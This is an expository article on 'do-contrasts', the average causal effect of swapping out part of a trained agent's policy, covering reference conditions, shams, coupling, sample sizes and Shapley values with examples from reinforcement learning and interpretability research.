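# Do-contrasts: testing whether an agent's learned behaviour helps it do a task

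## What it means for a learned behaviour to be useful

A do-contrast tests whether one part of an agent's learned behaviour helps the agent do its task. The experimenter runs the agent many times with that part and many times with something else in its place, then compares the average scores. Researchers run such tests, under various names, on game-playing programs, the internals of neural networks and software agents built from language models.

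Suppose an agent is trained to find a prize in a small simulated building. The prize is behind one of two doors, with equal chance, and there is a side room off the hall. In every run, the trained agent visits the side room before choosing a door, and it chooses correctly nine times in ten. The side room may have an arrow on the wall that points to the prize. Or the agent may be able to tell where the prize is from the hall, by a strip of light under the door, and visit the side room only out of a habit it learned early in training, when the hall was dark. Recordings of the agent's movements would look the same in both cases.

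Some trained agents have learned behaviours that may not help them do their task. *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained on a game called Invest by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The player can hand points to a banker, who disappears and later returns with more. The Green Banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps. All five agents learned to invest with the Green Banker, run to the far right corner, wait there, then run back when the banker reappears and invest again. Waiting beside the banker would earn more. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the length of the run matches the delay of the payout, and inferred that the agents had learned to expect the reward from touching the far tile. Their evidence is scores and replays. They did not hold an agent beside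 the banker to see how its score changed. The result is hard to predict, because the run wastes time but may also prompt the agent to invest again.

Some vocabulary makes the question precise. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks each action; Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a sequence of decision rules that take in the history of what the agent has perceived and decided so far. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, here from the hall to an open door. The environment pays out a reward rₜ at each step t, and the *return* is the sum of those rewards over the episode, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

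R = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

The *component* C is the part of the policy under test. In the building example, it is the habit of visiting the side room. In other cases it may be a message, a memory, an internal activation or a decision to use a tool. The *outcome* Y is the score the experimenter compares, such as the return or whether the agent succeeded.

Whether a learned behaviour counts as useful can depend on which outcome is measured. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states. When they ablated one of these states at every step on mazes, the share of correctly labelled cells hardly changed, but the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points. A single gap makes a path invalid even when nearly all its cells are correct.

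### Watching a behaviour and imposing it

An agent's success rate among runs in which it happened to visit the side room can differ from its success rate when an experimenter makes it visit. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, illustrate the difference with trips to the doctor. People who see a doctor are more often ill than people who do not, so P(illness | visit), the probability of illness given a visit, is high. But sending someone to the doctor does not make that person ill, so P(illness | do(visit)) is the ordinary rate of illness. The word *do*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, means that somebody set the variable from outside.

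For a simulated agent the operation is quite literal. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write the agent and its surroundings as equations that a computer evaluates step by step, with ω for the random seed:

- state of the world: wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)
- observation: oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)
- memory: mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)
- action: aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

To impose an action at step 3, the experimenter replaces the equation for a₃ with a constant, say a₃ = "enter the side room", and leaves all the other equations unchanged. The agent therefore sees whatever is in the room, stores what it would normally store, and picks its later actions using its own policy. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) defines a perfect do-intervention in general as one that forces chosen variables to preset values and keeps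 every other mechanism as it was.

A made-up case shows how far apart watching and imposing can lie. Suppose another agent visits the side room only sometimes. Half of its maps are small and half are large. It visits on 90% of the small maps and 10% of the large ones, and it finds the prize on 90% of small maps and 50% of large maps, visit or no visit. Among runs with a visit the success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. Among runs without one it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54%. The visit contributes nothing to that gap of 32 points. If the experimenter forces a visit on every map, the agent succeeds in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of runs, and if the experimenter forbids visits, it again succeeds in 70%. Map size is a confounder here, a common cause of the visit and of the success. (With the original agent, which always visits, there are no runs without a visit to look at, so the records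 do not permit even the misleading comparison.)

Déletang and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a trained agent. They placed a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the type of floor, sand or grass, always indicated which side the pill was on, while agent B had trained on every combination of floor and pill position. When the floor and pill were paired as in A's training, both agents turned left with probability 0.996 if the pill was on the left. The experimenters then set the pill's position independently of the floor. When they put it on the left, agent B still turned left with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536, barely above chance, because it had been following the floor. A do-contrast applies the same operation to a part of the agent instead of its surroundings.

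Statisticians often express this idea through *potential outcomes*. Each episode has two potential scores, Y(1), which the agent would get with the visit, and Y(0), which it would get without it. We can observe only one of them, because the agent either makes the visit or doesn't. The online text *2.1 Causal Models* calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and the usual way around it is to compare averages over many episodes.

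When an agent acts partly at random, the difference between two runs of the same task is partly luck. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of guidance for coding agents, writes the outcome of task i as Yᵢ(z, u), where z is the experimental arm and u is the random draw, which differs between runs. The average difference over many tasks can still estimate the effect of the arm, provided the arms are otherwise comparable. It is harder to establish whether the visit won one particular episode. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three levels of causal question, which they label seeing, doing and imagining. A do-contrast needs only the second level, while questions about what would have happened in a past case (did the hard braking prevent the accident?) belong to the third.

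### Four claims about one habit

A researcher who describes the side-room habit may be claiming that it occurs, that information about it can be read from inside the network, that it changes the agent's later actions, or that it raises the score. Only the last claim says that the habit is useful. Researchers have long been tempted to infer one of these claims from another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have tended to infer that a network uses some information merely because they could recover it.

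Occurrence is a matter of counting, and it settles little. All five Invest agents ran to their corner.

To find out what information is readable, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict some fact from a network's internal activations. If a probe can recover the arrow's direction after the agent has left the side room, the activations still contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this with synthetic tests in which probes extracted properties with high accuracy even though the task did not need them.

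Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further by removing the information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from context. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy, from BERT's activations, whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. After they erased the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. (When they hid the target word, as in BERT's training, the same erasure lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.) Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while erasing an equal number of random directions left it at 56.5%. So some of the information a probe can read matters a great deal to word prediction and some hardly matters, and across the six properties they tried, probe accuracy did not predict which.

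Rodrigues and Kang obtained a similar result on Sudoku. Probes on the network's states predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule, yet deleting the directions the probes had found did no more damage than deleting random ones. Ablating a whole state at every step lowered cell accuracy by about 19 points, so the network did depend on the state. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in a network that counts objects in images. Probes recovered little about the count from some activations, but swapping those activations flipped the network's answer.

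Behaviour can be informative to an observer without affecting anything. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which each agent's payoff depended on both agents' moves, and let them send each other messages without penalty. In one scenario, an agent's messages carried information about its own next move, which they call positive signalling. But the messages did not change what the other agent did, so there was no positive listening. Someone who only compared an agent's messages with its moves would have wrongly concluded that the agents were communicating.

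An effect on later actions is a stronger finding, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is useful. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), experimenters studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They overwrote the agent's internal representation of its plan, which made it form and carry out worse plans. This is good evidence that the plan steers the actions, but how much the agent gains from having a plan at all has to be measured separately.

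A behaviour can change an agent's choices without making it more successful. Suppose the hall is dark and the arrow points at random. The agent obeys the arrow if it has visited the side room, and otherwise always takes the left door. The visit changes the agent's choice in half of all episodes, but the success rate is 50% with or without it, because the visit turns a win into a loss in a quarter of episodes and a loss into a win in another quarter.

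*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes an information-gathering habit that does seem to help. Its agents first experiment on an unfamiliar system of variables and then have to use what they found. Agents without the experimenting phase did much worse. Agents that could watch the system but not intervene on it did better than those with no exploration, but still far worse than those that experimented. However, the researchers removed the experimenting phase from training as well as from testing, so the results compare agents trained with the habit to agents that never had it. They do not isolate how much a single trained agent's performance would drop if the habit were disabled.

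The four claims also aren't ordered so that usefulness requires all the ones before it. If a pressure plate in the side-room floor unlocked both doors, the visit would raise the score even though a probe would find nothing of interest in the agent's memory and the agent would pick the same door as before. Hu and colleagues add that showing that a component matters doesn't show what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once because it also upsets circuits downstream, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover.

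### The formula

The basic quantity is a difference between two averages:

E[Y | do(C = learned)] − E[Y | do(C = reference)]

E stands for the expected value, the average over all the episodes that chance could produce. In the building example, the formula is the average score when the experimenter keeps the agent's learned habit of visiting the side room, minus the average score when the experimenter replaces that habit with something else and leaves the rest of the policy and the building unchanged. Choosing the replacement is a separate decision. It could be walking straight to a door, or standing in the hall for as long as the visit would take. Since this agent always visits the side room, the experimenter can let it run undisturbed in the learned arm and needs to intervene only in the reference arm.

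If the success rate is 90% with the visit and 50% without, the contrast is +40 percentage points and the habit is useful. If the success rate is 90% either way, the habit does not improve it, but may still lower the return. With a penalty of 0.01 per step and a detour of ten steps, the contrast in undiscounted return is −0.1, even though the contrast in success rate is zero.

The do-contrast uses an existing formula. *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (2019), whose example is obesity and cancer, writes it as E(Y|do(X=x₁)) − E(Y|do(X=x₀)). Textbooks call this an average causal effect, which Hernán and Robins (2019) introduce in the opening chapter of *Causal Inference*. "Do-contrast" is a convenient label for an average causal effect in which part of a learned policy is set from outside and the outcome is the task score. It does not appear to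 be an established term with a defining paper. *Do* comes from Pearl's operator, and *contrast* is a common statistical word for a difference between experimental arms.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses "contrast" in this way, to mean a comparison that separates having knowledge from benefiting from it. A learning system first ran 80 trials in which it switched off a network's components, singly or in pairs, and fitted a model to predict the damage. It then had to choose which of six candidate pairs would do the least harm if switched off. In one arm, the system chose according to the model's predictions. In the other, it had the same history, fitted model and predictions, but took a pair that the experimenters had drawn at random beforehand.

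## How the comparison is built

To turn the formula into an experiment, researchers have to decide what counts as the side-room visit, what the agent does instead, and which buildings to include in the average. Different decisions give different numbers for the same habit, and each number can be correct. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers test tools and reusable skills in language-model agents, Zhang (2026) borrows a checklist from drug trials for making these decisions. Under the trial guideline ICH E9(R1), researchers specify the population, the treatment, the outcome, the summary (such as a difference in averages) and how they will handle events that interrupt the treatment. Together these define the *estimand*, the exact quantity they are trying to estimate.

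### The component and the level of the change

The side-room visit combines a walk of ten steps, a look at the arrow and a memory of the arrow's direction. Making the agent skip the room removes all three. If the experimenter lets the agent walk in but blanks the arrow, the agent loses only the information and still has to make the walk. The experimenter can also show the arrow in the hall, which gives the agent the information without the walk. The claim that "the visit is worth 40 points" is ambiguous until we know which of these changes it is based on.

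The experimenter also has to choose where to make the change. In the building, the simplest place is the agent's *actions*, where a few lines of code can override any move into the side room. The experimenter can instead change the *context*, by hiding the side door from the agent's view or, with a language model, deleting a passage from its prompt. With several agents, the experimenter can replace the *messages* that pass between them. Inside the network, the experimenter can overwrite *activations*, the numbers the network computes on the way to each move, or edit the *weights*, the parameters that training adjusted. These changes have different side effects. An agent steered past the side room may reach the doors in a state that never came up in training. An edit to the weights applies to every step of every episode and may alter other habits too.

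It helps to change only what the claim is about. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to copying activations from one run of a network into another, gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Setting some activations to zero disturbs whatever the model computes there, which may include the fact that the sentence is in English as well as which landmark it names. Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language.

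### The reference condition

Suppose now that the hall opens onto several side rooms. One has a correct arrow, and some of the others have old arrows that point to the wrong door. The trained agent picks a room, follows the arrow it finds there, and reaches the prize in 80% of episodes. The component under test is its choice of room, and the experimenter tries three replacements:

- The agent skips the rooms and goes by the light in the hall. It succeeds in 75% of episodes, so the contrast is +5 points.
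- The agent enters a room at random. It succeeds in 50%, so the contrast is +30 points.
- The agent always enters the nearest room. It succeeds in 82%, so the contrast is −2 points.

The +5 is the figure to use when deciding whether the agent should look in side rooms at all. The +30 shows that the agent picks rooms much better than chance, but it greatly overstates what the agent would lose without the habit, because looking in a random room is worse than looking in none. The −2 suggests that the agent's training produced nothing better than a one-line rule.

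*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gives a real example of this kind. A language model chose between two actions at each of 400 decision points in a simulated household. It chose correctly 86.50% of the time when it reasoned in writing first and 80.75% of the time without the reasoning, a contrast of 5.75 points. When the experimenters inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the other action, accuracy fell to 50.75%, which is 35.75 points below the accuracy with the model's own reasoning. This larger contrast includes the harm done by the bad argument, so it does not measure how much the model gains from its own reasoning.

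The common references, applied to the choice of room, each have a characteristic difficulty.

| Reference | What replaces the learned choice | What can distort the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent goes straight to a door | The agent also saves the time of the walk, and may meet a situation it never met in training |
| Random choice | A room drawn by lot | Random choices can do active harm |
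| Average value | For a stored number, its mean over many episodes | The mean may never occur in practice: halfway between "left door" and "right door" is a wall |
| Value from another episode | The room the agent chose in a different building | The value is realistic but may be wrong for this building |
| Earlier checkpoint | The room a half-trained copy of the agent would choose | If the copy also controls later moves, the contrast measures more than the choice of room |
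| Hand-written rule | The nearest room | The result depends on how good the rule is |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can lower performance. It can delete information that the rest of the system needed, or it can insert false information that misleads the rest of the system, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant value that does the least damage. They tried this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences in which it has to supply the right person's name. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero, 33.0% of the damage under the mean and 17.7% of the damage under a value from another input. Most of the apparent importance of a typical component therefore came from the choice of replacement. (Their measure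 of damage was the distance from the intact model's predictions. A do-contrast would use the task score.)

A random reference needs to be specified, because an agent can act randomly in many ways. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) replaces every action with an independent draw in which all actions are equally likely. Any distribution that ignores the circumstances would work there, because the aim is to find out which parts of the surroundings an agent can affect at all. The distribution matters in a test of usefulness, because an agent that moves at random at every step may never reach a door, whereas one that picks only its side room at random will still finish the episode.

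A hand-written rule is often the hardest reference to beat. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm whose main controller they left unchanged. When the arm seemed stuck, a small learned network, the corrector, took over for 40 steps and then handed control back. In a task with a hammer, the corrector raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7). They then replaced the corrector with a script that moved the arm back to where it had been 120 steps earlier. Triggered by a simple timer, the script raised success by 15.3 points. The corrector was therefore better than leaving the arm alone, but they detected no advantage over backing up and trying again. They had tuned the length of the takeover for the corrector and not for the script, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the corrector.

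*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* also includes an arm that uses a simple rule. In this arm, the system had the record of its earlier trials but no fitted model, and it scored each pair of components by adding the damage from switching off each one alone. An arm like this lets researchers test whether the fitted model improves on addition.

### Timing and what happens afterwards

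If the experimenter blocks the agent's move into the side room only at step 3, the agent's own policy chooses its actions again from step 4, and the agent may enter the room then. In that case, the contrast measures how much a short delay hurts the agent's performance. To test the habit of entering the room, the experimenter has to keep the room blocked for the whole episode.

The rule that governs the rest of the run after an intervention is the *continuation policy*. Zhang writes the value of taking action a in state s, and following policy φ from then on, as

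Q^φ(s, a) = E[Y^{a,φ} | S = s]

where Y^{a,φ} is the outcome under that action and that continuation. The effect of a visit in state s is Q^φ(s, visit) − Q^φ(s, skip). It can be large if φ follows the arrow, and it is zero or negative if φ always takes the left door.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a customer-support agent that sometimes proposes to cancel an order. One quantity is the effect of reviewing a single proposed cancellation on the final result when chance decides whether later proposals are also reviewed. Another is the difference in results between reviewing every proposed cancellation and never reviewing anything. These quantities differ because a review changes what the agent does next, and therefore which proposals come up later. For example, if each review catches the same underlying mistake, the first may help a great deal and the next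 five hardly at all.

The length of the corrector's takeover also matters. When Sheng and colleagues increased it from 40 to 80 steps, the success rate over three tasks fell by 4.2 points.

### Tasks, scores and budgets

A do-contrast is an average over a population of tasks, and a component may help on only some of them. The robot corrector's 13.5-point gain was on the hammer task, and it produced no detectable gain on three others. The pooled gain over all four tasks was 3.9 points, which doesn't describe any of them very well.

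Even within one type of task, the answer can flip from case to case. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics puzzle in which the player places objects so as to send a green ball to its goal. In one layout, removing a deflector made the solution fail and shrinking a red ball did not. In another layout of the same puzzle, shrinking the red ball made it fail and removing the deflector did not. The two solutions used different strategies. An average over both layouts would suggest that each object matters about half as much as it does where it is in use. (It is tempting to average only over runs in which the agent itself started the behaviour, but this brings in a selection problem, which is most pressing for language-model agents.)

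A trained agent is also one sample from the population of agents that training could produce. Running ten thousand episodes with one agent gives a precise estimate for that agent, but training with a different random seed may produce an agent with other habits. Sheng and colleagues trained their corrector with three seeds, and the gain on the hammer task ranged from 13.4 to 17.4 points.

The experimenter should choose the main score before seeing the results, along with a rule for handling runs that crash or reach the step limit. If the reference arm reaches the limit more often and the experimenter discards those runs, the reference arm will look better than it is. Counting those runs as failures is usually right if the agent would face the same limit in real use.

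Finally, a visit to the side room uses ten steps that an agent without the habit could use for something else. Zhang distinguishes two legitimate questions. If we want to know whether to switch the component on as it stands, the extra steps are part of what we are testing and need no correction. If we want to know the best use of a fixed budget of steps, both arms need the same cap, set in advance, and a rule for using those steps. Matching the arms afterwards on how many steps they used would not work, because the intervention itself affects that number.

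The two questions can have different answers. Zhang describes work by Hajimiri and colleagues on agents that operate websites. They increased a plain agent's step allowance from 10 to 15 and trimmed the page descriptions it received. Overall, the plain agent then matched or beat three methods that added machinery, often while processing less text. The budgets were only approximately equal.

### Removing, adding and retraining

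So far the experimenter has removed a component from an intact agent, which tests whether the agent needs it. The experimenter can also add the component to an agent that lacks it, which tests whether the component is enough. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose the prize is behind a lock with a two-digit code, and each of two side rooms shows one digit. An agent that visits both rooms always gets in. If the experimenter removes either visit, the agent has to guess one digit and succeeds 10% of the time, a contrast of 90 percentage points. An agent that visits neither room succeeds 1% of the time, and adding either visit raises this to 10%, a contrast of 9 points.

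Suppose there are two doors again, and both side rooms show the same correct arrow. If an agent visits both rooms, removing either visit doesn't lower its success rate, because the other room gives it the same information. But an agent that visits neither room can only guess, so adding one visit raises its success rate from 50% to 100%.

Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates. If an output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the output, and restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't recover it. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, and restoring only one recovers the output. Networks contain both kinds of arrangement. So if removing a component does no harm, the component may be useless, or the agent may have another that can do the same job.

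A further choice is whether to alter a trained agent or to train a new one without the component. The altered agent had no chance to adapt, so the test measures how far this particular agent depends on the component. Retraining measures whether training can find another way to do the job. (The agents described earlier that lost their experimenting phase in training as well as in testing belong on the retraining side.)

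Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured how much the results of ablation and retraining can differ. The networks labelled every position in a long sequence, and the component tested was a set of blocks that let each position draw on a longer stretch of its surroundings. On simulated genomes, cutting these blocks out of a trained network reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as training a network without them. On real human genetic data the ratio was 16.1. The blocks also contained layers that rescale values using averages over the whole sequence, which provide a useful summary of it. Cutting out the blocks removed some of these layers, whereas a network trained without the blocks got the summary through its remaining rescaling layers. When Tian took the averages at each position separately, ablation and retraining gave nearly the same result. Tian thinks the ablation figures are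 accurate but attribute the effect to the wrong component.

The mismatch can also go the other way. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a language model learned an unwanted behaviour from training text that warned against it. Holding four internal features at zero while the model wrote left the behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the same features held at zero reduced it to 0%. The author concludes that other pathways had compensated for the missing features. But the second result combines the effect of holding the features at zero with the effect of further training. Separating the two would require a model given the same fine-tuning without the features held at zero.

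Biologists face a similar problem with animals that recover from permanent brain damage, like the zebra finches mentioned earlier. According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, recovery may mean that the damaged area was never directly involved, or that another area took over its function.

### Sham interventions

An intervention usually changes more than its designer intends. Overriding the agent's moves may interrupt a manoeuvre, and adding any document to a language model's prompt makes the prompt longer. A *sham intervention* disturbs the agent in the same way but leaves out the part being tested. For the arrow in the side room, a good sham would be an arrow of the same size in the same place that points at random. If the direction comes from a recording of another episode, the sham is a *yoked control*, in which the signal has its usual statistics but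 no connection to the present building.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, built shams for agents that answer questions by looking things up. In one condition, they added a source that contained the correct answer. In the sham condition, the same source contained a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. When one added source was enough to answer the question, the agents' success rate was 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one, depending on the model. The presence of an extra source cannot explain that difference. But Luo and Peng point out that the difference combines the benefit of the correct answer with the harm of the wrong one, so they also ran an untouched arm with no added source.

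Where the intervention removes part of a network, a natural sham is to remove a random part of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested *circuits*, sets of network parts that supposedly perform a given task, and build this sham into their definition of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy with a random set removed − accuracy with the circuit removed) / accuracy of the intact model

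The random set matched the circuit in size and types of parts. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the random set. Li and Subramani then removed other tasks' circuits. When the parts were whole attention heads and processing blocks, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage than removing other tasks' circuits under one method of finding circuits, and 5.4 points more under another. These circuits were useful, but there was little reason to think they were specific to one task.

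Sometimes the appropriate sham is to run the agent again without intervening. Sheng and colleagues used the corrector to re-run the episodes that the robot arm had failed on the hammer task, and 63.5% succeeded. But 43.2% of the failed episodes also succeeded on a plain re-run, because the controller acts partly at random, so about two thirds of the successes with the corrector would have happened anyway. The net gain of 13.5 points in the success rate doesn't need adjusting for this, since plain re-runs also turn successes into failures and the two kinds of change cancel. As further shams, the experimenters paused the arm or had it make one fixed movement whatever the scene. Each changed the success rate by less than two points, so the interruption alone does not explain the gain.

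### Coupling and the number of episodes

The experimenter can run the two arms on separate episodes, give them the same random seeds, or save a run partway through and branch it. Déletang and colleagues used a simulator that can do all of this. It can rewind a run to any step, change one thing and continue. The way the two arms are linked is called their *coupling*. A good coupling cancels out luck that both arms share. If a building is so hard that the agent fails with or without the visit, a paired comparison shows no difference there. With separate samples, one arm could look worse because it happened to get more of the hard buildings.

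A shared seed does not guarantee a close match. In the robot study, the seed fixed the scene but not the controller's random choices. For 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the task, three runs with the same seed included both successes and failures. When the experimenters also fixed the controller's randomness, in a check on 100 seeds, all three runs had the same outcome for every seed. Language models are harder to make repeatable. Zhang cites a study in which over 90% of supposedly identical branches diverged in one set-up, even with random sampling turned off.

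Coupling leaves the average contrast unchanged but affects the counts of individual gains and losses. Suppose the component does nothing, and both arms succeed half the time on every task. Zhang calculates how often the agent will succeed without the component and fail with it. This never happens if the same luck decides both runs, but it happens in 25% of pairs if the runs are independent and in 50% if their luck is exactly opposed. The number of losses therefore doesn't show how many tasks the component harms. Even with three independent runs per arm, the arm with the component will score lower on about 34% of tasks by chance.

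How many episodes are enough? Take 200 episodes per arm, with success rates of p₁ = 80% with the component and p₀ = 70% without it. For independent arms, the approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

which comes to 10 ± 8.4 points, or 1.6 to 18.4. The component probably helps, but we cannot tell whether it helps a little or a lot.

Now suppose that the same 200 tasks appear in both arms. The agent succeeds only with the component on 30 tasks (gains) and only without it on 10 (losses), and on the other 160 the arms agree. The difference d is again 10 points, but the interval becomes

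d ± 1.96 √[((gains + losses)/n − d²)/n]

or 10 ± 6.0 points, which is about 4 to 16. The improvement comes from the agreement between arms. Independent runs with the same success rates would give about 48 gains and 28 losses, and the paired formula would then return the wider interval.

Measuring a small contrast takes far more data. An interval of ±2 points around the −2 in the earlier example would require roughly 3,000 episodes in each independent arm. With a few hundred, one could conclude only that the experiment detected no difference, which is weaker than finding that the two arms perform equally well. Sheng and colleagues decided in advance to call two interventions equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lay within ±5 points. The corrector and the timed script did not meet this standard consistently, even with 972 pairs.

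These formulas treat episodes as independent. If each task appears three times, the repeats resemble one another, and the analysis should resample whole tasks. Results can also drift between batches. When Sheng and colleagues ran identical code on the same 324 episodes in eleven separate rounds, the controller's success rate spanned 14.5 points, while chance would have produced a range of about 9. They could not find the cause. Running both arms together is therefore safer than comparing today's results with last month's.

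### A procedure

1. State the decision that the result should inform, then name the component and the main score in one sentence.
2. Choose the level of the change. Watch a few altered runs to check that the behaviour really disappears and that the agent can still finish the task.
3. Choose the references. Include deletion if the question is whether to keep the component, and a simple rule if the question is whether learning was worth the trouble.
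4. Fix when the change begins, how long it lasts and what controls the agent afterwards.
5. Define the population of tasks and draw a sample from it. Decide how many separately trained agents to include.
6. Set the step or compute limit for each arm, and decide how to score crashes and time-outs.
7. Add a sham arm, and re-run the unaltered agent to see how often its results change by themselves.
8. Run a pilot of perhaps 50 pairs. If a share D of pairs disagree and the difference is d, an interval of ±h needs about 3.84 (D − d²)/h² pairs. With D = 0.20, d = 0.10 and h = 0.05, that is about 290.
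9. Write down the analysis, including any margin for calling two arms equivalent and any correction for testing several references. Then run all the arms in one batch, on tasks that played no part in the pilot.
10. Report the average for each arm, the difference with its interval, the gains and losses, and what each arm cost to run.

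## What the difference proves in theory

Suppose the experimenter follows this procedure and finds that the agent's success rate is 40 points higher with its usual side-room visit than with the chosen replacement, with a narrow interval. The experimenter can then conclude that making the usual visit instead of the replacement causes this agent to do better, on average over these buildings, even if nobody knows how the visit helps.

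People usually want to conclude more than the difference proves. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a language model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers overwrite the activations at one layer and the model refuses more often, they have shown that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that this layer is the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

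### Components that depend on each other

Suppose an agent has two components, A and B, and succeeds in 90% of episodes if either is intact and in 30% if neither is. Removing A or B alone does not change the success rate, but removing both lowers it by 60 percentage points. Now suppose a second agent succeeds in 90% of episodes if both components are intact and in 30% otherwise. Removing either one lowers its success rate by 60 points, so the two effects add up to 120 points, which is more than its entire success rate.

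| | Either is enough | The agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Success with A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success with only one of them | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Success with neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 0.6 |
| Loss from removing both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Interaction | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Each single contrast is correct, but it describes an agent whose other component is in place. Single contrasts are not shares of the agent's performance, so there is no reason to expect them to add up to it.

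The *Shapley value*, from game theory, does divide the total into shares. The experimenter starts with an agent that lacks all the components and restores them one at a time. A component's Shapley value is the amount it adds, averaged over all possible orders. For two components, with v for the success rate and ∅ for an agent with neither,

value of A = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

If either component alone is enough, A adds 0.6 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. If the agent needs both, A adds nothing when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. A and B each average 0.3 in both cases, which sums to the joint effect of 0.6.

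But the Shapley value no longer distinguishes the two agents. An engineer could delete A from the first agent without hurting its performance, while deleting it from the second would cause most episodes to fail. To tell the agents apart, the experimenter can run all four arms and calculate the interaction, v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅), which is negative when the components duplicate each other and positive when each depends on the other.

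Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced Shapley values to the study of networks with several parts removed at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied the method to a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. Deleting neuron 0 with all eleven of its connections hardly changed the score. Cutting only one of those connections, a loop from neuron 0 back to itself, did more damage than any other single cut.

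Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. One input excites it and the loop suppresses it, so without the loop the agent freezes. Cutting the input as well restored the score. Deleting the whole neuron is also harmless, because that removes the output that makes the agent freeze. Neuron 0 ranked first among all the neurons by Shapley value.

Whether neuron 0 is important depends on the goal. It can be deleted to make the network smaller, but someone who wants to know what keeps the agent moving should start with it, and would have overlooked it by deleting neurons one at a time. A do-contrast on the intact agent directly shows whether the neuron can be deleted, whereas a Shapley value averages over many badly damaged agents that nobody would want to run.

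Shapley values also take a lot of computation. N components have 2^N combinations, about a thousand for ten components and a million for twenty, and each combination needs enough episodes to measure a score. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 random orders, and only 100 when they studied pairs of connections. The choice of reference condition matters here too. According to *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), wrong baseline values can make a joint effect of many variables look partly like several effects of fewer variables.

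*Representation in large language models* (2025) calls redundancy ubiquitous in both biological and artificial networks. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, is more cautious and distinguishes two kinds, using a philosophers' example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, either one alone would have broken the bottle. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's is only a backup. Researchers have found backups in language models, where some components take over after others are ablated. But Mueller knew of no confirmed case of the first kind in a large language model, and thinks that parallel components more often each add a measurable amount. Backups are easier to search for, because the experimenter can remove a component that matters and then test the others again.

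### What a zero average can hide

In the earlier example of a dark hall and an arrow that points at random, the visit had a contrast of zero. The contrast is +50 points in the half of the episodes where the arrow is right and −50 in the half where it is wrong. An agent that could tell right arrows from wrong ones would gain a lot from visiting.

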